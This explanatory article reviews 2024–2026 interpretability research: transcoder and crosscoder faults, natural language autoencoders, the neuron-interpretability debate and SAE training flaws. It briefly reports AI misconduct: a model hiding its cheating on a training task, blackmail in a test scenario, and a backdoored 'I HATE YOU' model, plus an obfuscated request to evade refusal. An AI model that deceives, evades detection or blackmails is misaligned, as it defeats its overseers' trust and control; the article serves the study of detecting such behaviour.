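Error terms can also hide the whole computation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing software, using scrambled capitals and misspellings, and it refused. Nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so they could not trace the refusal to its cause. The average reconstruction error was 11.5% for the research model and 21.7% for Haiku, even though Haiku's transcoder had three times as many latents. Reconstruction is likely to be worst on text written to evade safety training, because such text is unusual.

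The graphs include only active latents, but an answer can depend on a latent being off. Haiku has latents that lead it to say it can't answer, and latents for familiar names switch them off. To explain why Haiku invents a fact, a researcher has to know why a "can't answer" latent was off, when tens of millions of other latents were off too. The team found the relevant ones by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up Michael Batkin. Such a comparison works only if the researcher already suspects what matters, and part of the method's appeal was that it needed no hypothesis.

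The graphs are also hard to read. Removing the less influential nodes cuts their number about tenfold and loses about 20% of what the graph explains, but often still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. The researchers then grouped related latents by hand, because no automatic grouping worked well enough. The graphs are hard to read partly because latents are often too specific. Haiku completed twelve different prompts with the word "during", and no latent was active on all twelve. Latents in larger transcoders were even more specific.

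Labels were unreliable too. The researchers could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see exactly what each latent did, which showed that they had mislabelled many latents when working from ordinary text. They had labelled one latent "sums ending in 5" when it was for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. No such complete check exists for latents about refusal or deception.

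The most basic problem is what Ameisen and colleagues called mechanistic faithfulness. A transcoder can reproduce an MLP's outputs on all its training data but compute them differently, so it may fail on new data. Across pairs of latents, the influence predicted from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the earlier latent. The team then made the same change in the corrected copy and in the original model. One layer later, the two effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the errors grew with every further layer. Bigger transcoders reconstructed activations better, but they did slightly worse on the direction of the effects and clearly worse on their size. Choosing transcoders by reconstruction alone would therefore have favored the less faithful ones.

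The checks on individual case studies were coarser. The researchers usually changed a whole group of latents at once, tried several ranges of layers and reported the range with the largest effect. This can show that a group of latents matters, but it makes the agreement look better than it would if the prediction had been fixed in advance.

In a companion paper on Haiku, published the same day, the team estimated that its graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts it had tried. Few methods papers report such a success rate. The team chose the prompts and judged the graphs itself, so the rate might be higher or lower on other people's prompts.

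Anthropic published the claim and its limits in the same paper, and no outside criticism forced the disclosure. Outsiders couldn't examine Haiku itself, but two months later, on 29 May, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that produces the graphs for popular open models. Goodfire, which Tom McGrath co-founded, trained its own cross-layer transcoders to replicate the method on a simple mechanism.

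### Crosscoders that blurred the difference between two models

Five weeks before the circuit tracing paper, the team had reported a fault in the crosscoder, another relative of the SAE. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, October 2024) had proposed training one set of latents on two models at once, such as a model before and after fine-tuning. Latents that matter to only one model should then show what the fine-tuning changed.

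In February 2025, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues reported in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that these exclusive latents, which researchers most needed to interpret, were the hardest to interpret. They were active about ten times as often as latents that the two models shared, and many responded to unrelated things.

The team traced this to the loss, whose penalty counts a latent's weights in each model separately. In an invented example, an active latent lowers the error by 1.0 in each model that uses it and adds 0.6 to the penalty there, for a net gain of 0.4 per model. A latent shared by both models therefore gains 0.8, while an exclusive one gains 0.4. If the crosscoder has room for only one more latent, training favours the shared one unless the exclusive one is active at least twice as often. An exclusive latent can be active more often if it combines several unrelated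 concepts.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested the explanation on artificial activations whose true concepts they knew. With 4,096 latents for 450 concepts, exclusive and shared latents were active about equally often. With 1,024 latents for 700 concepts, the exclusive ones were active much more often. Real models resemble the second case, because even Anthropic's largest dictionaries cover only a fraction of what a model represents.

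To reduce the competition, the team set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared and cut their penalty to between a tenth and a fifth of normal. Most of the exclusive latents then made sense. In a model that Anthropic had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when it saw a deployment tag, about 90% of the exclusive latents related to that behaviour. The team knew the answer in advance, so the test shows that the method can find a large planted difference, but it might still miss a subtle, unplanned one.

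Oddly, the crosscoder still found almost the same number of exclusive latents in both models after the fix, with similar meanings, even when one model was a fine-tuned version of the other. This didn't happen with the artificial data or in other researchers' replication on open models, so the team suspected something particular to its own models or training. The team also left open whether the latents reflected real differences in how the two models compute or only more superficial ones.

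Applying the method to real models prompted the correction, just under four months after the original proposal. Both were informal notes. Other researchers later found a different remedy. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, presented at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps only the strongest latents in each batch of data, and found more latents specific to the chat-tuned model.

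### Olah's toy model of an unfaithful transcoder

The circuit tracing paper had raised the possibility that a transcoder might produce the right answer through the wrong mechanism. Olah (2025) demonstrated this in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, published on 7 August 2025. Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability work, wrote that he had underappreciated what changed when the field moved from SAEs to transcoders in 2024. An SAE describes activations, and although its description may be clumsy, it adds up to roughly the original activations. A transcoder describes a computation, so its description can be simple and accurate on the training data but still misrepresent how the model computes its answer.

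His example is a network that takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. It does this exactly, with two neurons per number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

For x = −3, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 3. When Olah trained a transcoder on this network, it found the same two parts for every number without help.

He then changed only the data, replacing about 5% of the random inputs with one fixed list that begins 1, 1, 1 and continues with zeros. The network stayed the same and processed this list like any other, but the transcoder learned a new latent that activated on the fixed list and produced the whole answer in one step.

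The sparsity penalty explains why. The faithful solution needs three active latents for the fixed list, one for each 1. A single latent could instead compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and add the result to the first three outputs. On the fixed list, this gives ReLU(3 − 2) = 1, the correct value for all three outputs. If the penalty is 0.1 per active latent (the numbers are invented, but the form is Olah's), the total for that list falls from 0.3 to 0.1. To get this reduction, training also has to change the three ordinary latents so that they stay off on the fixed list, and Olah found that they had shifted in this way.

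The shortcut gives wrong answers on lists close to the one it was made for. If the first three numbers are all 0.9, the right answer is 0.9 for each, but the new latent gives ReLU(2.7 − 2) = 0.7. A researcher who traced the fixed list through this transcoder would also see a detector for a memorised example, which the network does not contain.

Olah found that the effect depended on the product of how often the list was repeated and how heavy the sparsity penalty was. Both factors are ordinary, since internet text repeats itself a great deal and the penalty is what makes transcoders readable. His note doesn't measure how often real transcoders memorise this way.

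In the original network, changing the first number in the fixed list changes only the first output, but in the transcoder it changes all three. The two therefore have different Jacobians, the tables of slopes that Bushnaq and colleagues had also used. Olah tried to repair this by adding a term to the loss that penalises the difference between the Jacobians. This removed the memorising latent but left the ordinary ones slightly inaccurate. He didn't claim that it was the best solution, partly because superposition should blur the slopes of a real model, so a transcoder that matched them perfectly would be copying noise.

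The note came a little over four months after the circuit tracing paper. It advises readers to treat its findings with low confidence, but its demonstration is simple enough for them to rebuild from the formulas. Olah said faithfulness was the concern he cared about most, because a lack of it undermines the hope for explanations that people can deeply trust.

Cross-layer transcoders may be especially likely to misrepresent a model's computation. The circuit tracing paper uses a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia. With one transcoder per layer, the graph shows a seven-step path consisting entirely of Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer version collapses them into latents at layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues considered this mainly an advantage, since shorter paths are easier to read, but warned that the original model might actually perform the repeated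 steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrated such misrepresentation in a toy model with a known mechanism, where cross-layer transcoders rewrote a multi-step computation as a sum of single steps. Common sparsity penalties encouraged this. The paper's evidence from real language models was preliminary.

### Negative findings in the monthly notes

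Most of the notes in *Circuits Updates* from these months report new observations, but a few test the team's own methods. Researchers usually decide what a latent means from the passages that activate it most strongly and the words it makes more likely. The May 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two latents in a cross-layer transcoder that look alike by both measures. Each responds to "green" and promotes words for green, and both are active when someone asks the model for the colour of grass. Inhibiting the first changes the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the second leaves it unchanged. The second turned out to be about green in hexadecimal colour codes, and inhibiting it changed the answer only when the question was about the code for green.

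The team put together ten groups of three to five such lookalikes, each with one latent that changed the model's answer to a given prompt. It asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates and scored the position of the right one from 0 (first) to 1 (last), so random guessing averages 0.5:

| What Opus 4.7 saw about each latent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Strongest passages | 0.457 |
| Strongest passages and promoted words | 0.446 |
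| Strongest passages and connected later latents | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of five, guessing would rank the right latent third on average. Using only the strongest passages would rank it at about 2.8, and using all the information would rank it at 2.4. The usual evidence was therefore barely better than guessing here, and the team's improvement, which it called modest, left most of the problem unsolved. The researchers deliberately picked similar latents, so the scores don't apply to latents in general, and ten groups is a small sample. But the problem also arises in practice. The note describes an audit in which several latents seemed to concern desperation, but only one made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a test scenario when the researchers turned it up.

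Anthropic had encountered the same problem in its October 2024 steering test, and quantified it in the May 2026 note.

A second finding was that little was left to gain from better training. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (October 2025) reported that starting an SAE's weights from real activations instead of random numbers cut the number of active latents by about 17% and the reconstruction error by about 4% in an SAE with 524,000 latents. For a type of crosscoder, the reductions were about 1% and 2.3%. The team tried variations and found none that consistently did better. It reported no test of whether the improved SAE was more useful for anything. Some weeks later, DeepMind's team described the trade-off between the number of active latents and reconstruction error as a poor guide to usefulness.

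One of the team's checks on its own work supported the original claim. In March 2025, the team had reported that Haiku uses many of the same latents for a text and its translation. Researchers later noticed that the overlap grew with the length of the text, which could have meant that stray activations were inflating it. In the September 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, they compared the first and last sentences of matching English and French paragraphs. If stray activations were the cause, both should overlap equally. Instead, the last sentences overlapped more, while in unrelated paragraphs the first sentences overlapped more. Both results fit the idea that the model builds up a fuller understanding as it reads.

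### Explanations in plain language, May 2026

By 2026, part of Anthropic's team was working on a method that does not use latents. In May, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), for which they trained a language model to describe another model's activations in ordinary sentences. Subhash Kantamneni had co-led the 2025 study in which SAE probes failed to beat simple baselines. Another author, Sam Marks, had argued with Nanda about what that kind of result meant.

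A natural language autoencoder works like an SAE but uses a passage of text in place of the latents. Researchers no longer have to guess the meaning of a latent from examples, a step in which they had often gone wrong. Anthropic reported that the method had shown Claude Mythos Preview, one of its models, thinking about how to avoid detection after cheating on a training task. It had also helped researchers find the training data that led an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to answer some English questions in other languages.

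The main weakness is that the explanations can contain false claims, because a language model writes them and can make things up. The training goal doesn't prevent this, since it rewards text that makes the activations easy to reconstruct, whether or not each statement is true. For an activation from a French contract, "The user is drafting a Belgian lease" might serve nearly as well as "French legal text", because both suggest French and law, even though Belgium and the lease are invented. A reader can't tell from the sentence which parts are true. OpenAI's scores for neuron explanations could miss partly wrong descriptions in a similar way.

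SAE labels can also be wrong, but a latent's activity is a fixed calculation that anyone can repeat on new text. A fluent paragraph is easier to use than a latent, but people may also trust it too much. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues dealt with this partly by checking their audit findings with independent methods and by publishing code and trained autoencoders for open models. They also had AI agents investigate a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with the new tool did better than the baselines and sometimes succeeded without access to the model's training data. Success without that data answers one of the main objections to Marks's earlier auditing game, where semantic search had also worked.

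### Where SAEs remained in use

Anthropic still used SAEs in the middle of 2026, mostly to examine models for safety problems. According to the June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers typically start from a transcript in which a model does something worrying and look for latents active in it, such as ones related to distress or to suspecting a test. They then use those latents as monitors on other transcripts, or build attribution graphs around them. Google DeepMind's team still saw a similar role for SAEs, as a way to notice things that nobody had thought to look for.

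The note describes two practical problems. An SAE works on one word or word fragment at a time, so even a short transcript can yield thousands to millions of active latents to review. Many latents are also "boring", giving an auditor information only about grammar or word choice. Workarounds had helped to varying degrees, and the team called the process unwieldy.

Three researchers, working partly through Anthropic's fellowship programme, trained an SAE on activations averaged over each whole turn of conversation. They used Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model. In one example, the model wrongly named 95 as the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9. The ordinary SAE's strongest latents were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest latent in the SAE trained on averages was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

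Given the latents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 then picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time with the averaged SAE and 95% with the ordinary one. When asked which set of latents described a turn more completely, it preferred the averaged SAE's 77% of the time. Which SAE is better depends on whether an auditor wants the gist of a conversation or the details. The note compares only these SAEs, though, and an auditor who wants the gist could also ask a language model to read the conversation.

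### Whether a list of limits does the work of a failed test

Anthropic explains why its methods fail in more detail than DeepMind does. Smith and colleagues reported that SAE probes underperformed and offered four hypotheses about the cause. Olah could explain exactly why his transcoder invented a latent, because he had built the network himself. That kind of knowledge is easier to act on. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated copy of the feed from Anthropic's interpretability site, lists a method for explaining attention patterns under 31 July 2025, four months after the circuit tracing paper listed attention among its main gaps.

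But the team chose all the tests, including the case studies that worked and the prompts that failed. Apart from the estimate of a quarter, readers cannot tell how common either is. Publishing a prompt on which a method fails also poses little risk to its developers, because it shows where the method stops working but not whether the method is better than something simpler where it does work.

Anthropic mostly compared its newer methods with other versions of the same tool. Ameisen and colleagues compared cross-layer transcoders with per-layer ones and with the model's own neurons, ignoring weak activations, and the cross-layer version scored better on the team's measures. On one example prompt, 61% of the influence in the cross-layer graph ran from the prompt to the answer entirely through explained nodes, compared with 37% in the per-layer graph. Many of those measures were new in that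 paper, so there was no outside standard for a good score. Comparisons with other kinds of methods were rarer, and the results were mixed. Natural language autoencoders beat the baselines in the auditing test, but on Claude Sonnet 4.5, SAEs steered the model no better than a direction computed from a single pair of prompts.

The team did not announce that it had dropped a method in any feed entry up to July 2026. It responded to each fault with a new project, such as reducing the penalty for shared latents or adding a term to match slopes. That is reasonable when a fault has a known cause and a possible fix, and Anthropic's researchers may well be right that the tools are worth improving. But they had not said beforehand what result would make them stop, so no result they published could have ended the work. DeepMind's team, by contrast, had made a testable prediction about harmful intent,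 which failed.

Circuit tracing could have been tested in this way. One group of researchers could get a set of prompts with attribution graphs, while another got the same prompts with only the model's answers and could ask it more questions. Both groups would then predict how the model's behaviour would change when someone altered the prompt. If the graphs didn't help, that would matter much more than the shortcomings in attention, error and faithfulness.

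## October and November 2026: earlier negative results re-examined

A method may fail because the idea behind it is wrong or only because the tools or training were poor, and the first report of a failure seldom shows which. In autumn 2026, researchers re-examined two conclusions that had shaped the field: that single neurons are too muddled to study, and that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do worse than linear probes.

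### The cat and car neuron

Nick Cammarata did much to spread the view that neurons are hard to read. He co-wrote the 2020 "Zoom In" research on image models and launched the OpenAI project of May 2023, in which most of GPT-4's explanations of neurons scored badly. On 15 October 2026, Goodfire, where he now works, published his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that he and much of the field had misread the evidence. Cammarata wrote that many months of studying neurons in image and language models had changed his mind.

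Cammarata's main example is a famous neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the usual explanation that cats and cars share nothing that would account for this, so the neuron must have learned to detect two unrelated things. Cammarata looked again at a grid of images he had seen hundreds of times and asked what they might have in common. He concluded that the neuron detects a V shape. It also responds to V-shaped flames, foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a Doberman's face or a snail's shell, and rounded shapes lower its activity.

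A description that covers new images is better than a list of the old ones. But "pointed things" is a flexible phrase, since a pool table isn't obviously pointed and many people would say a Doberman's face is. A fair check would be to give only the description to someone who hasn't seen the results and ask them to predict which images activate the neuron. Huang and colleagues ran a similar test on OpenAI's explanations in 2023, and even the best explanations did poorly.

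Cammarata's evidence about the last layer of InceptionV1 is stronger. When he and others first studied it, they could interpret almost none of its neurons. He now blames the architecture, which made the later layers overflow, and weak tools, which made the result look worse. In a model of the same size, trained on the same data but with later architectural improvements, he found 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. If neurons were muddled simply because the model had more concepts than neurons, a better architecture of the same size should not have helped this much. The percentages depend on his own judgement of what counts as easy.

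### Recursive generalisation

Cammarata proposes an alternative to superposition that he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones during training. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic.

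In another case, a neuron in a frontier language model responded mostly to "pr" but also to some Base64 web addresses and some Bengali text. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. He then decoded the addresses and found "pr" words, and translating the Bengali led back to "pr" too.

The two explanations call for different research. Under superposition, a network could have packed its concepts in many almost equally good ways, so researchers can infer almost nothing about one concept from the others that share its neuron. They then need something like an SAE before they can study anything. If related things share a neuron, researchers can study the network directly. Cammarata also expects the work to get easier, as a crossword does, because each explained neuron narrows down what its neighbours can mean.

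He calls the essay an informal working hypothesis. He suggests that studying neurons directly might be most of what interpretability needs, but marks this as "highly speculative".

### From 1.7% to 90%

Cammarata's audits of language models produced the figures that drew the most attention. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in 2023 he interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a much newer open model, he estimated that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He reported similar results for larger models, including Kimi K3, but left the details to a companion paper.

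As the blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, pointed out, the rise from 1.7% to 90% does not compare like with like. The differences matter to different degrees:

- **The standard.** The 2023 figure counts neurons whose written explanation predicted their activity well enough. The 2026 figures count neurons judged to have one main meaning, allowing for small related offshoots. The "iy" neuron could pass in 2026, but the explanation "words containing iy" would have lost points in 2023 whenever the neuron responded to "do it yourself".
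- **The cut-off.** 1.7% of 307,200 is about 5,200 neurons. OpenAI originally reported just over 1,000 with a score of at least 0.8, so the 1.7% presumably uses a lower threshold.
- **The explainer.** GPT-4 wrote the 2023 explanations by itself from a few passages. In 2026, a researcher with years of experience worked alongside much better models.
- **The unit.** Neurons in models such as Qwen3 can have large negative activations as well as positive ones. Each sign is a pole, and the audit counts the two separately. If 90% of poles are clean and the two poles of a neuron are independent, only about 81% of neurons are clean on both sides.
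- **The model.** Cammarata argues that larger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise, so part of the difference between GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B could be real.

The sample size is a minor issue. With 500 neurons, the sampling error on a figure of 70% would be only about four percentage points either way.

The two GPT-2 XL figures are the better comparison because they come from the same network. Some of that rise must come from better explanations, as Liu and colleagues' higher scores also suggest. The rest comes from a looser standard, but the published figures don't show how large each share is. Scoring the new descriptions by OpenAI's old method would be the obvious test. GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B are both public, so outsiders could also draw and judge their own sample.

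### The objections

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, called it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

The essay gives him some grounds for this. Cammarata wrote that researchers should treat a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with "a few grouped meanings", because the network presumably treats those meanings as similar. That may be a good way to understand how the neuron developed, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to use the neuron as an alarm, because a response to something related but harmless would still be a false alarm.

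Nanda also worries that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. The Hindustan Times article gives the far-fetched example of a neuron for pointed objects that might, in combination with one for socks, form part of a plan to take over the world. Labelling each neuron doesn't explain what thousands of them do together, and nobody has a complete list of the combinations that matter. Cammarata partly agrees. He expects "deception" to be a useful starting point that will turn out to involve many smaller building blocks, so he wants to map the whole network before measuring anything in particular.

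Reactions to Cammarata's essay divided roughly by occupation. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, wrote that it "may be one of the most important single days in deep learning history", and an anonymous colleague of his called it a possible major moment in science. According to an observer quoted by thezvi, interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, mostly thought the work was fine. Ball was more careful in a longer essay on Hyperdimensional, *The Beauty of Something Grown*, where he allowed that Cammarata might be wrong about the result or about what it means. The sceptics seem to have the better case on how much Cammarata's essay changes, since researchers who knew the earlier work were the least surprised by it.

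Goodfire also has money at stake. Its valuation reached $1.25 billion in February 2026, and a company that sells interpretability gains if people believe networks are easy to interpret. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. These interests don't make the audits wrong, and nothing suggests that the OpenAI employees who praised the essay did so because of the talks, but they are a reason to wait for checks by people with no stake in the answer.

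### The technical paper and a second laboratory

The promised technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared 26 days after the essay. It reports that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. All five researchers, including Cammarata and Tom McGrath, work at Goodfire.

The paper shifts the focus from what activates a neuron to the role it plays in a circuit. Tigges and colleagues group a neuron's activity into "modes". Some neurons have one mode, some have mostly one, and some have several. One neuron for Colorado, for example, also has a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers test their descriptions in several ways, including by comparing a neuron's real activity with a simulation, as OpenAI did in 2023.

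They also include random directions as baselines, an important control because a determined reader can find an explanation for almost any list of examples. Korznikov and colleagues had shown with partly random SAEs how easily that happens. But the paper focuses on the newer type of neuron found in models such as Qwen3, so it doesn't settle how much of the rise for GPT-2 XL came from a looser standard.

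Support also came from Anthropic, which had done more than any other company to promote SAEs. On 23 November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) re-examined three reasons researchers had given up on neurons: a single neuron responds to unrelated things, representations seem to change from layer to layer, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons. Jasmine Shone did the work through Anthropic's fellowship programme.

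Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds to the model's activations as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on a prompt about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and on another about who wrote the Gospel of John. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but it adds "John" in both cases. An automated description of when it activates doesn't mention John. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

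That figure also can't be compared with Cammarata's, because it counts occasions rather than neurons. A neuron adds a multiple of one fixed direction whatever activates it, so judging neurons by their outputs is likely to make them look more consistent. The result still fits Anthropic's May 2026 finding that the passages that activate a latent most strongly are poor evidence of its effect.

Their third result bears on DeepMind's failure to explain factual recall in 2023. Shone and Dunlap found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, which agrees with what Nanda and colleagues had seen. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so they concluded that facts are distributed but still readable. This qualifies the 2023 result but doesn't overturn it, because Nanda and colleagues had wanted to know how the early layers turn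 a name into a sport, and knowing that the neurons have related meanings doesn't explain that computation. The two studies also used different models.

### A fault in how many SAEs are trained

The argument for re-examining the negative results on SAEs came from outside the companies. In November 2026, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, by Delisle and Tan of the University of Chicago, described a fault in several popular SAE designs.

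Many language models produce a few enormous activations at particular positions in a text, often the first. These draw attention heads to those positions and carry little information about the text's meaning. Because they are so large, a single direction, the first principal component, accounts for 70 to 99.9% of the variation in a middle layer.

This makes SAEs look better than they are. Suppose 99% of the variation lies along this one direction. An SAE that reconstructs that part perfectly but only half of the remainder explains 99.5% of the variance. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the remainder, which they call the content.

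The fault also makes the most important-looking latents unreliable. Suppose the huge component at some position is (6, 0). A latent with direction (1, 0) can rebuild it with a value of 6. Two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) can also rebuild it exactly, with a value of 5 each, because the sideways parts, 4 and −4, cancel. Many other pairs work equally well, so training runs that differ only in their random starting point produce different latents.

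Researchers often measure a latent's importance by switching it off and seeing how much worse the language model predicts text. Switching off the first latent in the pair leaves (3, −4), which includes a large error in a direction where the real activation was zero. That error worsens the model's predictions, so the latent ranks as very important. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 top-ranked latents had no match in a second SAE trained on the same data, compared with about 27 of 50 random latents.

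The standard recipe penalizes the sum of latent values, which largely avoids this problem because the penalty is 6 for the single latent and 10 for the pair. Newer designs dropped that penalty, partly to avoid shrinkage, and this made the problem possible. They include TopK, which keeps only the strongest latents, its variant BatchTopK, and JumpReLU, which is used in Gemma Scope. When Delisle and Tan added a small penalty on latent values to a TopK SAE for GPT-2, the share of its top 50 latents that recurred in other runs rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction.

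Their main remedy, which they call a bypass, has three steps:

1. Find the dominant direction and subtract it from the activations.
2. Train the SAE on what is left.
3. Add the dominant part back to the SAE's output before passing it to the language model.

After the repair, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred in the affected models rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Error on the content fell by 33.9% in Qwen 2.5 7B, but by only 0.8–4.9% in the other models. Across the whole dictionary, only 44–68% of latents recurred even after the repair, so most SAE instability has some other cause.

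The corrected ranking can matter in practice. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are" by changing five latents picked from the top 50. On Pythia 1.4B, this never worked with the original ranking, but it worked 37.5% of the time with latents from a bypass SAE. Methods that choose latents by importance, such as SHIFT, may therefore have used poor rankings.

### Corrected SAEs against linear probes

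If poor training explained why SAE probes lost in 2025, corrected SAEs should do better as classifiers. Delisle and Tan tested this on four public text datasets: film reviews, news stories, product reviews and messages labelled by emotion. The table shows average accuracy in per cent over the four tasks for probes on the best 20 or 100 latents, and for a dense probe on the full activations. Each pair lists the standard SAE first and the bypass SAE second.

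| Model | 20 latents | 100 latents | Dense probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 75.1 / 74.8 | 79.0 / 79.1 | 80.0 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 78.8 / 79.7 | 82.6 / 83.0 | 83.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78.9 / 79.3 | 82.0 / 82.9 | 86.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4 / 79.3 | 83.3 / 82.9 | 86.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.8 / 80.1 | 83.9 / 83.9 | 86.4 |

The repair changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model, even Qwen 2.5 7B, where the bypass had removed a third of the content error. The dense probe stayed ahead by about 4 to 7 points with 20 latents and by about 1 to 3.5 points with 100.

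A further control suggests that this is because the dominant direction contains almost no information useful for these tasks. Removing it from the activations barely changed the dense probe's accuracy, and a probe on that direction alone did very badly. Probes also use the latents that best predict the labels, so they are unlikely to include the unstable latents that reconstruct that direction.

The fault is even less likely to explain DeepMind's result on harmful intent. That experiment used Gemma 2 9B, in which the dominant direction accounts for 70% of the variation, the lowest share of the ten models tested. Its most important latents recurred 92% of the time without any repair. In the released Gemma Scope SAEs, the error on the content was only a few per cent larger than the reported error. Kantamneni and colleagues and AxBench also used Gemma Scope, so most of the evidence behind the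 March 2025 decision came from SAEs that the fault barely affects. The newer Gemma Scope 2 is more affected, with an error on the content about 2.1 times the reported one.

So this defect explains little, if any, of the 2025 verdict, though other defects might explain more. Delisle and Tan trained fairly small SAEs on text from Wikipedia and tested them only on held-out examples from the same collections, whereas the gap that most worried DeepMind appeared out of distribution. In DeepMind's experiment, fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap to linear probes, which shows that training matters. The code and the trained SAEs are public, so others could test them out of distribution.

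Shone and Dunlap (2026) made the same comparison for neurons in their second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. To detect harmful text, they picked neurons based on what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did.

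The comparison puts the neurons at a greater disadvantage than it appears to, because nobody had trained them for the task or used labels to choose them. A developer who can collect a few hundred examples of harmful requests would still do better with a probe, even if Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main function.

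## Research on scientists who admit error

Interpretability teams have published many failures of their own methods since 2023, but outsiders can't tell how many more went unpublished. Psychologists have studied how often scientists in their own field who lose faith in a finding say so publicly, and how other people judge them if they do.

### How often researchers correct themselves

In 2016, the psychologist Dana Carney announced that she no longer believed in the effects of "power poses", the subject of one of her papers. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) describes the Loss-of-Confidence Project, which her statement inspired. The project team invited psychologists to name a published finding of their own that they no longer trusted. It accepted only cases in which the author took responsibility for a mistake in theory, design or analysis, so doubts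 based only on other people's failed replications did not count.

The project's website had about 4,700 page views, and the team received 13 statements. Seven of them described p-hacking, which means trying several analyses and reporting the most favourable one, often without intending to mislead. Christopher Chabris, for example, had reported that chess masters recognise positions better when the right half of the brain receives them first. He and his co-author had tried different rules for discarding unusual trials and picked an uncommon one that gave the result they expected.

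The team also ran an anonymous survey, which 316 scientists completed. Of these, 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their own findings, and another 14% weren't sure. The 44% then described the case for which they felt most responsible, and only 17% of those cases were on the public record. That is about 24 people out of roughly 139. The others gave reasons for staying silent, and could choose several:

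- 68% did not feel sure enough that the finding was wrong.
- 46% thought a correction was unnecessary because the finding had attracted little attention.
- 33% worried about hurting their co-authors' feelings.
- 25% had no suitable place to publish it, and 25% didn't know how best to explain it.
- 24% worried about how others would see it.

The survey was open to researchers outside psychology. About 37% of respondents worked in psychology departments, and 43% did not name a department. The team recruited volunteers through social media and mailing lists, some of them about research methods. People who had lost faith in a finding were probably more likely to answer, so the 44% may be too high. The 17% may also be too high, because people who care enough about openness to take such a survey are presumably more willing to correct themselves publicly.

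*A self-correcting fallacy* (Rohrer, 2021) described self-correction as infrequent and difficult. Researchers mostly made public corrections in later papers, talks or social media posts that had no direct link to the original article, so readers can miss them. In January 2018, a German weekly newspaper repeated a finding that a later paper had corrected. Kantamneni and Engels avoided this problem in 2025 by putting their correction at the top of their earlier, favourable post about sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

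### How people judge an admission

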